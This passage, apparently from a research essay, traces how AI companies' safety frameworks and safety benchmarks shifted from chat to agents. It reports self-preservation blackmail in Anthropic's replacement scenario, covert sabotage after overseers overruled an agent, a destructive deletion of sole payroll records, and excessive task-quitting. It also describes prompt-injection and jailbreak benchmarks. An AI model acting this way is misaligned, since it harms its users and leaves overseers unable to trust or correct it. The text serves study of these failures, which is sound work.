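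Experts disagreed about the revision, Fortune (2025) reported. Some praised its clearer categories and greater emphasis on replication and on models evading safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but could now release a High-risk model if it judged the safeguards sufficient. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks, and warned readers not to trust the company's list of changes.

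The measurability criterion seems to me the hardest to defend. An ability can be dangerous before anyone knows how to measure it, and long-range autonomy is a likely example. OpenAI can fairly reply that a threshold nobody can test for will never trigger anything, but that is a reason to develop the tests sooner and doesn't show that the risk is smaller.

OpenAI downgraded long-range autonomy in April 2025, after releasing its Operator agent in January. If attention simply followed capability or products, the category should have become more important then. A company that sells agents has a commercial reason not to want a threshold for autonomy, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

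### Manipulation comes back

By contrast, METR lists harmful manipulation among the risks in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which came out five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The companies were applying different criteria to much the same risk, since it is unlikely that one company's models had become dangerously persuasive while the other's had become harmless.

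In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements and covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) records that Anthropic added early risk tiers for manipulation to its own compliance document in March 2026. Both documents are separate from the companies' main frameworks, so anyone who read only the main frameworks would miss this coverage.

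### Twelve companies compared

Eight of the twelve companies in METR's comparison list AI research, autonomy or loss of control as a risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA do not, although NVIDIA considers a model's autonomy when it assigns a risk level. Only Magic, which builds coding models, still listed autonomous replication by name. Eleven companies cover biological weapons and two cover manipulation. Cohere's list is the closest to the older focus on harmful outputs, and includes malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code.

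All five companies that published their first framework in 2023 or 2024 cover autonomy or loss of control in some form. Of the other seven, which published theirs in February 2025, only Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do. Agents had improved a lot by then, so if companies were simply responding to what models could do, the later frameworks should have been more likely to mention autonomy.

A better explanation is that the early group included companies whose staff already took the old arguments seriously. Many of the later companies probably published because they had promised to. Sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the next summit was in Paris in February 2025. However, twelve companies is a small sample. If the four exceptions were distributed at random, all four would be in the later group about 7% of the time.

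A company's framework can cover a risk that the company isn't ready for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Still, safeguards against loss of control were among the weakest parts, with companies typically describing open research questions rather than a plan.

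### What changes under the headings

A company can keep the same list of risk categories while weakening the promises attached to them. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure such changes across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. The study covers 710 commitments, meaning statements that a company will, or may, do something. For each commitment in an older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it in the newer one. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, the scope of a commitment, who had to act, or how firmly the company was bound.

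Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework's binding text. OpenAI's 2025 revision did this to 30 commitments and strengthened two. In one such change, Anthropic replaced its 2023 commitment to pause if its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. In 2024 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately.

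The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those are included, a little under half of all material changes weakened the frameworks. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a framework as weakening, but excluding them only lowers the 75% figure to 70%. The coding is a bigger concern, because versions of Claude did much of it, Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. Repeat runs by language models gave similar results, which suggests that the method is consistent but not necessarily correct.

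Zhu also checked whether companies had owned up to the changes in their published summaries.

| How the company's own summary treated a material change | Share |
|---|---|
| Identified it clearly | 36% |
| Mentioned the general area only | 34% |
| Missed it | 30% |

OpenAI's summary clearly identified 18 of 42 changes, so thezvi was right to distrust it. It didn't mention, for example, a new footnote under which a model adapted from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. Across all companies, summaries didn't clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. That gap almost disappears if vague mentions count as disclosure, so it isn't strong evidence that companies were hiding weakened commitments.

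Only 30 of the roughly 480 material changes, including additions, concerned which capabilities a company would test for. The rest were about things like thresholds, methods, security and oversight. Google DeepMind, for instance, kept its category for AI research but deleted the example "2x" from its description of a dangerous acceleration. The table of versions above is therefore a fair guide to what companies were thinking about, but it doesn't reliably show how much they had committed to doing. Zhu didn't sort the changes by risk, so we can't tell from the study whether promises about autonomy weakened more than promises about weapons.

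### Early, or just cheap?

Both of the company safety frameworks that existed in 2023 covered autonomy, though AutoGPT and similar agents mostly got stuck at the time. Anthropic chose autonomous replication as the danger to cover. No product was replicating itself, so the concern came from older arguments about AI risk. This would be expected if companies were anticipating dangers rather than reacting to existing products.

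A sceptic would say that promises about machines that don't exist are easy to make, because a threshold doesn't constrain a company until a model gets near it, and a serious-sounding policy is good publicity in the meantime. Anthropic's admission that its first autonomy threshold was partly a placeholder supports this view. The timing does too, since the threshold stopped being binding in October 2024, the same month that Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude that could control a computer.

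Anthropic loosened its promises again in 2026, when it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which may well be true but was just as foreseeable in 2023.

A company acting in good faith would also revise its policy as it learned more, including by replacing placeholders with something better. A fairer test is whether a threshold ever made a company do something expensive. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons did. The company's current protections, which mostly protect against harmful outputs, include filters designed to resist jailbreaks, limits on who can bypass those filters, and rewards for people who find flaws.

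OpenAI took on a large safety expense in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stronger safeguards by citing the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web reported that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the training and use it covered. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for about two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. These measures came when one model had become able to attack real systems and another had done so, which fits capability tracking and salience better than anticipation.

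The 2023 text is therefore good evidence that some people at these companies were thinking about autonomous action early, but much weaker evidence that the companies were spending heavily on it. ARC's test of GPT-4 is stronger evidence of practical work, because somebody had to build the software and run it. The staff behind a policy also matter, but outsiders can find it hard to establish even whether a team exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

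## How safety benchmarks changed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Unlike safety frameworks, most safety benchmarks come from outside the big AI companies. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Universities and nonprofits had built 69 without any company's involvement, while companies working alone had built 30. Benchmarks therefore reflect what a wider group of researchers thought worth measuring, and before 2024 these researchers measured almost only text.

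### Text datasets up to 2024

| Year | New datasets in the review |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 | 43 |
| 2024 (to 17 December) | 59 |

Of the 25 safety datasets published by the end of 2021, 14 measured social bias, and 13 of those included gender bias. Datasets covering many harms at once became prominent in 2022, when Anthropic and Meta released several. Jailbreak datasets came next, with 13 published since August 2023. By 2024, a quarter of new datasets each dealt with one narrow problem, such as privacy.

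The format of the tests also changed. Early tests often gave the model an unfinished sentence to complete, which suited the language models of the time, while later ones mostly asked questions as a chatbot user would. Researchers were building tests for the models they had, which is weak evidence for capability tracking.

The review by Röttger and colleagues included only text that anyone could download and fit into a prompt. It left out images, audio and datasets for models that write code. The prompt requirement also excluded tests such as a simulated mailbox that changes as an agent works through it, so the review covers chat testing well but is a poor guide to when agent testing began.

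They also checked which safety datasets companies had used when releasing models. The top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024 came from 29 releases. In 13 of these, the company reported no safety results, and in 11 of the other 16 it relied at least partly on private data. The 29 releases used only 14 of the public datasets, and the five most popular dated from 2020 or 2022. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to bring out common misconceptions, was used most often, in eight releases. Companies were slow to adopt new benchmarks, so the growth in the table reflects researchers' interest much more than companies' practice.

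### Scoring a reply

HarmBench is a typical chat benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe a test with four steps.

1. The tester picks one of 510 harmful behaviours. In one, the model gets a profile of an imaginary voter and has to write her an email claiming that a political party is stuffing ballot boxes. The list draws on the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI.
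2. The tester sends the request, either plainly or as a jailbreak, and records the reply.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, decides whether the reply does the harmful thing.
4. The tester calculates the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful replies ÷ attempts

If 30 of 200 attempts produce harmful replies, the rate is 15%. Lower is safer.

A safety benchmark's result depends heavily on the judge that scores the replies. Mazeika and colleagues found that several classifiers from earlier work made mistakes on simple but unusual replies, such as one that begins with a refusal and then complies. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks by swapping their scoring methods. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of replies unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% unsafe.

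### Scoring an action

An agent benchmark has to give the model something to act on, and ToolEmu, from 2023, did this with simulated tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 generated the response each tool would have given, and a language model then judged whether the agent had done something risky. The 144 test cases cover accidents, with a well-meaning user who often leaves out something important. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real test environment. But ToolEmu also raised false alarms. When people reviewed the failures, they confirmed only 69% as real risks.

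*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It uses ordinary code rather than a language model to simulate the tools and judge the results, because a hidden instruction that fools the agent might also fool the model. The agent's tools change the data in these settings, and a program checks the data before and after. For example, if the user asks for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and a hidden instruction asks for the most expensive hotel in Paris, the program only has to check which hotel the agent booked.

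AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker's goal in that setting:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases

It reports three scores:

- benign utility = user tasks solved ÷ user tasks, with no attack
- utility under attack = cases where the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects ÷ all cases
- targeted attack success rate = cases where the attacker's goal is achieved ÷ all cases

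The two utility scores matter because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a program to detect attacks reduced this to 8%.

*AgentHarm* tests how agents respond to users with bad intentions. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) suspected that a model's resistance to harmful questions might not carry over to tasks with many steps. They wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, then expanded the set to 440 by adding versions with hints or fewer details. One task asks the agent to find someone who sells fake passports and email them an order. The agent's tools are harmless imitations, so its actions have no effect outside the test. A scoring program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only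 whether the email asks for a passport.

An agent that passes some of these checks gets a partial score for harm. A separate score records refusals. Every malicious task also has a harmless version, in this case emailing a consulate about a lost passport. An agent that fails at both tasks probably lacks the skill to do them, but if it completes the harmless one and refuses the malicious one, its safety training has probably worked.

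### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company considering a model as an office assistant gives it a chat test with 20 requests for help destroying a firm's financial records. The model refuses all 20, so the attack success rate is 0%.

The company then connects the same model to a simulated shared drive that is almost full. The user asks it to free at least 10 GB. The drive contains a file with instructions for staff to ask before deleting any records. The agent finds a large, old folder that holds the only copy of the payroll records, deletes it and reports that it has freed 12 GB.

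| Check after the task | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 10 GB is free | Pass |
| The payroll records still exist | Fail |
| The agent asked before deleting records | Fail |

Nobody attacked the model or asked it for anything harmful, so its training to refuse harmful requests did not apply. A HarmBench-style classifier that read only the final message would not flag it. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, addresses this problem with ATBench, a benchmark that covers an agent's whole sequence of actions.

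### From two agent benchmarks to dozens

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only two came out in 2023, while Röttger and colleagues counted 43 new text datasets that year. Growth was sharpest in 2025. The true total is probably higher than 40, because *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found 80 safety or security benchmarks for agents that use tools.

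Newer tests are also more demanding. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark in which some of the instructions an agent encounters are helpful, so an agent that ignores them all will probably fail some of its tasks. Researchers still publish chat benchmarks. *LJ-Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with crimes in the United States, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines chat and agent tests. The table is a selection, so gaps in it mean little.

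| Year | Benchmark | Type | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic Red Team | Chat | Varied attempts to provoke harmful replies |
| 2023 | AdvBench | Chat | Harmful requests |
| 2023 | MACHIAVELLI | Agent | 134 text-based games that reward unethical choices |
| 2023 | ToolEmu | Agent | 144 cases of possible accidents with tools |
| 2024 | HarmBench | Chat | 510 harmful behaviours |
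| 2024 | AIR-Bench 2024 | Chat | 5,694 prompts |
| 2024 | AgentDojo | Agent | 629 prompt-injection cases |
| 2024 | AgentHarm | Agent | 440 malicious tasks |
| 2025 | RepliBench | Agent | 86 tasks involved in self-replication |
| 2025 | SHADE-Arena | Agent | Secret sabotage under supervision |
| 2026 | AgentLAB | Agent | 644 attacks spread over long tasks |
| 2026 | AgentDyn | Agent | Prompt injection in shopping, coding and daily life |
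| 2026 | LJ-Bench | Chat | Requests for help with crimes |
| 2026 | ForesightSafety Bench | Both | 94 kinds of risk |

It is unclear whether chat benchmarks kept appearing at the same rate. Röttger and colleagues counted 37% more new datasets in 2024 than in 2023, and expected another record in 2025. But *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, shows that new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, fell 18% to about 47 in 2024, and fell more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that researchers were turning from making new tests to improving existing ones.

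The two counts differ in scope because Solanke's catalogue includes some tests of agents and Röttger's includes some training data. Agent benchmarks were multiplying in 2025, so if Solanke's total fell that year, the number of new chat benchmarks probably fell too. However, the catalogue may have missed a lot of recent work. The safest conclusion is that chat benchmarks were still appearing in 2026, probably more slowly than at their peak.

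Researchers also kept using the older benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) used results from 77 models on HarmBench and 82 on AIR-Bench 2024.

### Had chat tests become too easy?

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model does so well that the scores no longer separate them. Saturation would give researchers a good reason to look for harder tests, and some chat tests did become saturated. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined the June 2026 results of HELM Safety, a standard collection of safety tests, and counted an answer as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it full marks. Even by this standard, the pass rate on the saturated tests was 92% to 94%. On HarmBench it was 67%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

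Tong and colleagues also found that nearly all of the more than 20 models they tested did well on basic content safety but much worse on risky behaviour by agents. However, adding jailbreaks made the content tests hard again for some models, and the attack success rate against Meta's Llama models rose at least several-fold.

The saturation of chat benchmarks came too late to explain the first agent benchmarks. In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 automated attacks on 33 models and defences, and found no defence that worked against all of them. Chat safety was still unsolved, and there were still difficult tests for it, when researchers built AgentDojo and AgentHarm later that year. Saturation may have encouraged the growth in agent benchmarks in 2025, although hard chat tests were still available.

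### Better models, better tests

A more convincing reason is that models had become good enough to test. By 2024 many developers offered models that could call outside tools in a standard way, and AgentDojo relied on this. Better models also made the tests easier to build. ToolEmu, for example, used GPT-4 in place of real software.

Test results also meant little unless the agents were reasonably competent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. WASP, a 2025 paper that tested web agents, called this "security by incompetence". In its tests, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often couldn't finish what the attackers wanted.

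The dates fit fairly well with the explanation that agent benchmarks followed improvements in what agents could do, rather than their fame. If fame were enough, AutoGPT should have led to many new benchmarks, but only two appeared in 2023. One of these, MACHIAVELLI, came out in April, too early to be much of a response. If the research took a year, the increase should have come in 2024, but the sharpest growth came in 2025. By then agents worked better, but companies were also selling them, so the growth could have come from better capabilities, more attention, or both.

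Anticipation explains the changes in safety benchmarks less well than it explained the company documents. Li and colleagues sorted the 40 benchmarks by what pressures the agent to misbehave.

| Source of the pressure | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hostile material in the agent's surroundings | 13 |
| Other agents | 9 |
| The way the task or its rewards are set up | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
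| A malicious user | 4 |

The six benchmarks on agents' own tendencies, all from 2025 or 2026, are closest to the old arguments about machines that protect themselves and gather resources. RepliBench, the first benchmark devoted to self-replication, came about two years after OpenAI published the results of ARC's one-off replication test on GPT-4. An earlier benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, measured power-seeking in 2023, but only in text games.

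### Easy citations

A cynical explanation for researchers' move to agents is that a new kind of benchmark is an easy way to get cited. According to Solanke, AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, although it was only ever a preprint. Datasets had also become easier to make. Röttger and colleagues found that 58% of those published in 2024 reused older data, up from 23% in 2023.

But AdvBench is a chat benchmark, so its success gave researchers at least as much reason to build more chat benchmarks. Most new benchmarks are also far less successful. Solanke put only seven of the 195 benchmarks in the "Popular" category, which requires either many citations or acceptance as a community standard. The code for 137 of the 195 was stale, which suggests that many researchers lost interest after publication.

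Researchers' hope of being cited probably helps explain why there are so many benchmarks. It explains the shift from chat to agent benchmarks less well, unless early work in a new area gets more citations than work in a crowded one. Comparing citations for chat and agent benchmarks of the same age would test this, but Solanke's published figures don't include that comparison.

### "Safetywashing"

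A rising safety score may simply mean that a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

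| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37% |
| HarmBench, with three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in games | −50% |
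| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as progress on safety. They blame public relations, grant applications, and a habit of calling anything a safety team publishes safety research. TruthfulQA was the public safety dataset that companies used most often when releasing models, yet a company can raise its score just by training a bigger model.

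A problem can be important even when the correlation is high, but Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should spend their time on something else if ordinary progress will fix it. This is a good argument against some chat benchmarks but not all of them, since the HarmBench tests came out well. It therefore gives little reason to prefer tests of actions to tests of words.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined whether safety benchmarks for agents measure safety or just general capability. It tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks, including AgentHarm and part of AgentDojo, and also measured the models' general ability. In earlier results, more capable models tended to score worse on MACHIAVELLI and to be easier to attack on AgentDojo, which suggests that agent-safety scores don't simply rise with capability.

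Agent safety benchmarks may not measure safety well. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 measure only safety, so an agent can get an excellent score by refusing every task. Simplified simulations are used in 34, although more realistic tests tend to find more unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues also ran 12 models through four agent benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

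Some disagreement is reasonable, because refusing a criminal and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills. But the disagreement isn't limited to agent benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models in a similar order, while safety tests with the same label didn't. It cautions that the safety tests aren't necessarily badly made, since a single label may cover several different things. For a company choosing between models, a good score on one safety benchmark is still weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

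## Experiments comparing refusals in chat with behaviour in action

Several experiments have tested whether a model that refuses to write a scam email also refuses to send one. In most of them, refusals in chat carried over to tool use only in part. If they had carried over fully, chat safety work would have protected agents too, and much of the separate work on agents would have been unnecessary.

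| What goes wrong | Example | Could training on chat refusals prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a harmful user | It sends a scam email on request | Yes, if the refusal carries over |
| The agent obeys planted instructions | It forwards receipts to a stranger because of hidden text on a web page | Rarely, because the instruction can look harmless |
| The agent causes harm while pursuing a legitimate goal | It deletes the only payroll records to free up space | Mostly not, because nobody asks for anything harmful |

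### The same request in chat and in a browser

In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Scale AI built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for browser agents, each with a matching chat version. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for eight models. In one chat request, the user wants an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number. In the browser version, the agent has to write that email to a particular address. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that the agents wouldn't hurt anyone.

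GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot but attempted 74% as a browser agent. Refusals fell least for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, whose agents attempted only 11% and 10%. GPT-4o also judged the results and made some mistakes in both directions, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of 62 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues tested why models refused less often as browser agents than in chat. Giving the models imitation tools without a browser had little effect on refusals. Putting a very long web page before the chat requests weakened only Gemini's refusals. They suspect that companies had not trained the models to refuse while working as agents. In some runs, the agent wrote that it couldn't help and then carried on with the task.

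*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which a web agent failed to refuse 47% of malicious tasks that the same model had always refused by itself.

BrowserART came out before the number of agent benchmarks grew steeply in 2025, so researchers who moved to agents that year had a technical reason to do so. That reason may not have been their motive, and the paper can't explain why companies were already writing about autonomy in 2023.

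### Did newer models close the gap?

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (February 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked as an assistant with simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Users tried to get information they shouldn't have in about four-fifths of the 17,420 usable runs and made legitimate requests in the rest.

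With ordinary instructions, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of the runs with harmful requests. The other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Explicit safety instructions raised Claude's rate to 95% and GPT-5.2's from 31% to 73%. Much of Claude's lead came from using tools less often. In runs where the models used a tool, all six were unsafe at similar rates.

Even with the safety instructions, in about 5% of the harmful-request runs the model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. Some of these cases may be less worrying than a model saying one thing and doing another. An agent might open a record, realise what it contains and then decline to hand it over. This still counts as a failure in the scoring because opening the record was forbidden.

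Cartagena and Teixeira compared words and actions within the same run, so they didn't test what each model would have done in plain chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did test this in October 2026, using five open models and 384 harmful requests per model. Their main measure was:

failure to carry over = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

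| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refusals that failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama looked equally safe in chat, but when the models had tools, Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's low failure rate is less reassuring because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

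Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in each model. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. These reductions came mostly from the models no longer using tools at all. The weakened pattern therefore explains at most part of the gap.

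These results call for caution because the requests with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. The five models were also well behind the best ones available in October 2026. Some leading models clearly still had the gap in early 2026, but these two studies can't show whether it persists in the strongest models released since.

### When the agent has to notice the harm

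Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, varied how well a request hid its harmful purpose and how many steps the task took. They gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, with 53 simulated tools. The agents refused less often when the request hid its purpose better.

The models also refused less often when they had to choose the tools themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 78% of the harmful tasks when the researchers supplied the right tool for each step, but only 39% when it had to choose. GPT-5's rate fell from 91% to 78%. When the researchers asked beforehand whether a task might be harmful, the models almost always said yes. The question is a strong hint, but the answers suggest that the models could recognise the harm and often didn't use that knowledge while working.

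Longer tasks had no consistent effect. Some agents looked safer on them only because they got stuck.

Most of the agents decided whether to refuse at the start, much as a chatbot decides whether to answer a question. Agents outside the GPT-5 family stopped partway through fewer than 6% of tasks. GPT-5 made about three quarters of its refusals after it had begun work. On average, it carried out 14% of the harmful steps, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on single chat replies gives a model little practice at stopping midway, which is a useful skill for an agent.

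Training on text can still help. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports small trials in which models were trained to refuse in writing, with no tool calls in the training data. In three cases the refusals appeared to carry over to tool use, and the models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. With other models the same training damaged tool use, and two of them stopped calling tools even for harmless requests.

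### Harm without a harmful user

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks. The agents used a real browser, command line and file system inside a closed-off environment. In some tasks the user had bad intentions. In others the user was honest but someone else, such as a customer or colleague, tried to manipulate the agent. In the rest, nobody meant any harm.

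The agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks with benign-seeming prompts. For example, GPT-4o put a secret access key directly into a company's code because that was the quickest way to make the program work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was unsafe in only 30% of the tasks with a malicious user, but in 86% of those where nobody meant harm. Its training had apparently made it much better at spotting harmful requests than at recognising when its actions would have harmful consequences.

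Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed the tasks to contain a danger and left out runs in which the agent got stuck before reaching it, so these rates don't mean that agents mishandle most ordinary work. The agents may have done even worse on these tasks than the published rates suggest, because the AI judge rated only 36% of a sample of GPT-4o runs unsafe, while human reviewers rated 72% unsafe.

The manipulated agents behaved unsafely in 45% to 69% of tasks. In one task, a customer persuaded agents to give an unauthorised discount. The same request would be fine coming from a manager, so the agent has to judge whether the person asking has the authority to do so. A model trained to reject harmful content may not have learned to make that judgement. Prompt injection poses a similar problem.

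The models behaved unsafely least often in tasks that involved spreading malicious content, such as abusive messages to staff. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 28% of these tasks, whereas the models did so in 72% to 86% of tasks that risked compromising computer security. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the lower rates to training against toxic content. This is good evidence that chat safety training protected agents when the harm was in the text itself, though not in every model, since OpenAI's o3-mini still behaved unsafely in 75% of the malicious-content tasks.

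Accidents may need a remedy other than refusal. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models through the 144 accident scenarios in ToolEmu and told them to quit if they lacked information or couldn't rule out bad consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4's safety score rose most, from 1.0 to 2.2, but it quit 72% of the tasks. Its helpfulness barely changed, partly because it had scored only about 1 to begin with.

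### The blackmail experiments

The best-known experiment on agents pursuing legitimate goals is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. A model manages email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that the company is changing direction and will replace it that afternoon, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The experiment tests whether the model will blackmail him without being told to.

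Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after a small change to the prompt. When the company posed no threat to the model and did not conflict with the model's goals, none of the models misbehaved.

An earlier version of the story, in the system card for Claude 4, had already attracted a lot of press coverage. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called it one of the card's "most entertaining details". This is some evidence that salience explains where attention went. An access key left in a program is a much duller story, but an agent could easily make that mistake at work.

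The obvious objection is that Anthropic wrote a story that led naturally to blackmail. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the board was unreachable, and his likely successors agreed with him. Fortune (2025) reported that the tests limited the models' choices. Later work by Anthropic partly supports the objection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI character to act. Training Claude on stories about well-behaved AIs made it misbehave less.

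Anthropic had openly said that it closed off the ethical options, because it wanted to find failures before they happened to anyone and a forced choice made the models easier to compare. In another experiment, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. The Next Web (2026) added that the harm is the same if the model is only playing a role, which seems right, since an agent with a working email account can send the threat either way. These points show that the behaviour was possible and that safety training hadn't ruled it out, but they don't make the 96% a forecast of how often it would happen.

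Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents.

Part of their remedy was also chat training, on conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as training on a set of agent scenarios about 28 times as large, even though those scenarios closely resembled the test. Adding unneeded tools to the model's existing harmlessness exercises also helped. So chat training can make an agent safer, and teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to carry over better than showing it examples alone.

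According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has scored zero on the test. The result is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, a research agent's managers have overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did, although many interfered openly. Another scenario involved the older problem of obeying a harmful user, but spread the harm over a series of small requests. GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a payment from investors and refused only when asked to falsify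 the board minutes.

Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the sabotage scenario while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results do not support ranking the models.

### From simulated tasks to deployed systems

A rough formula shows what is missing from all these experiments:

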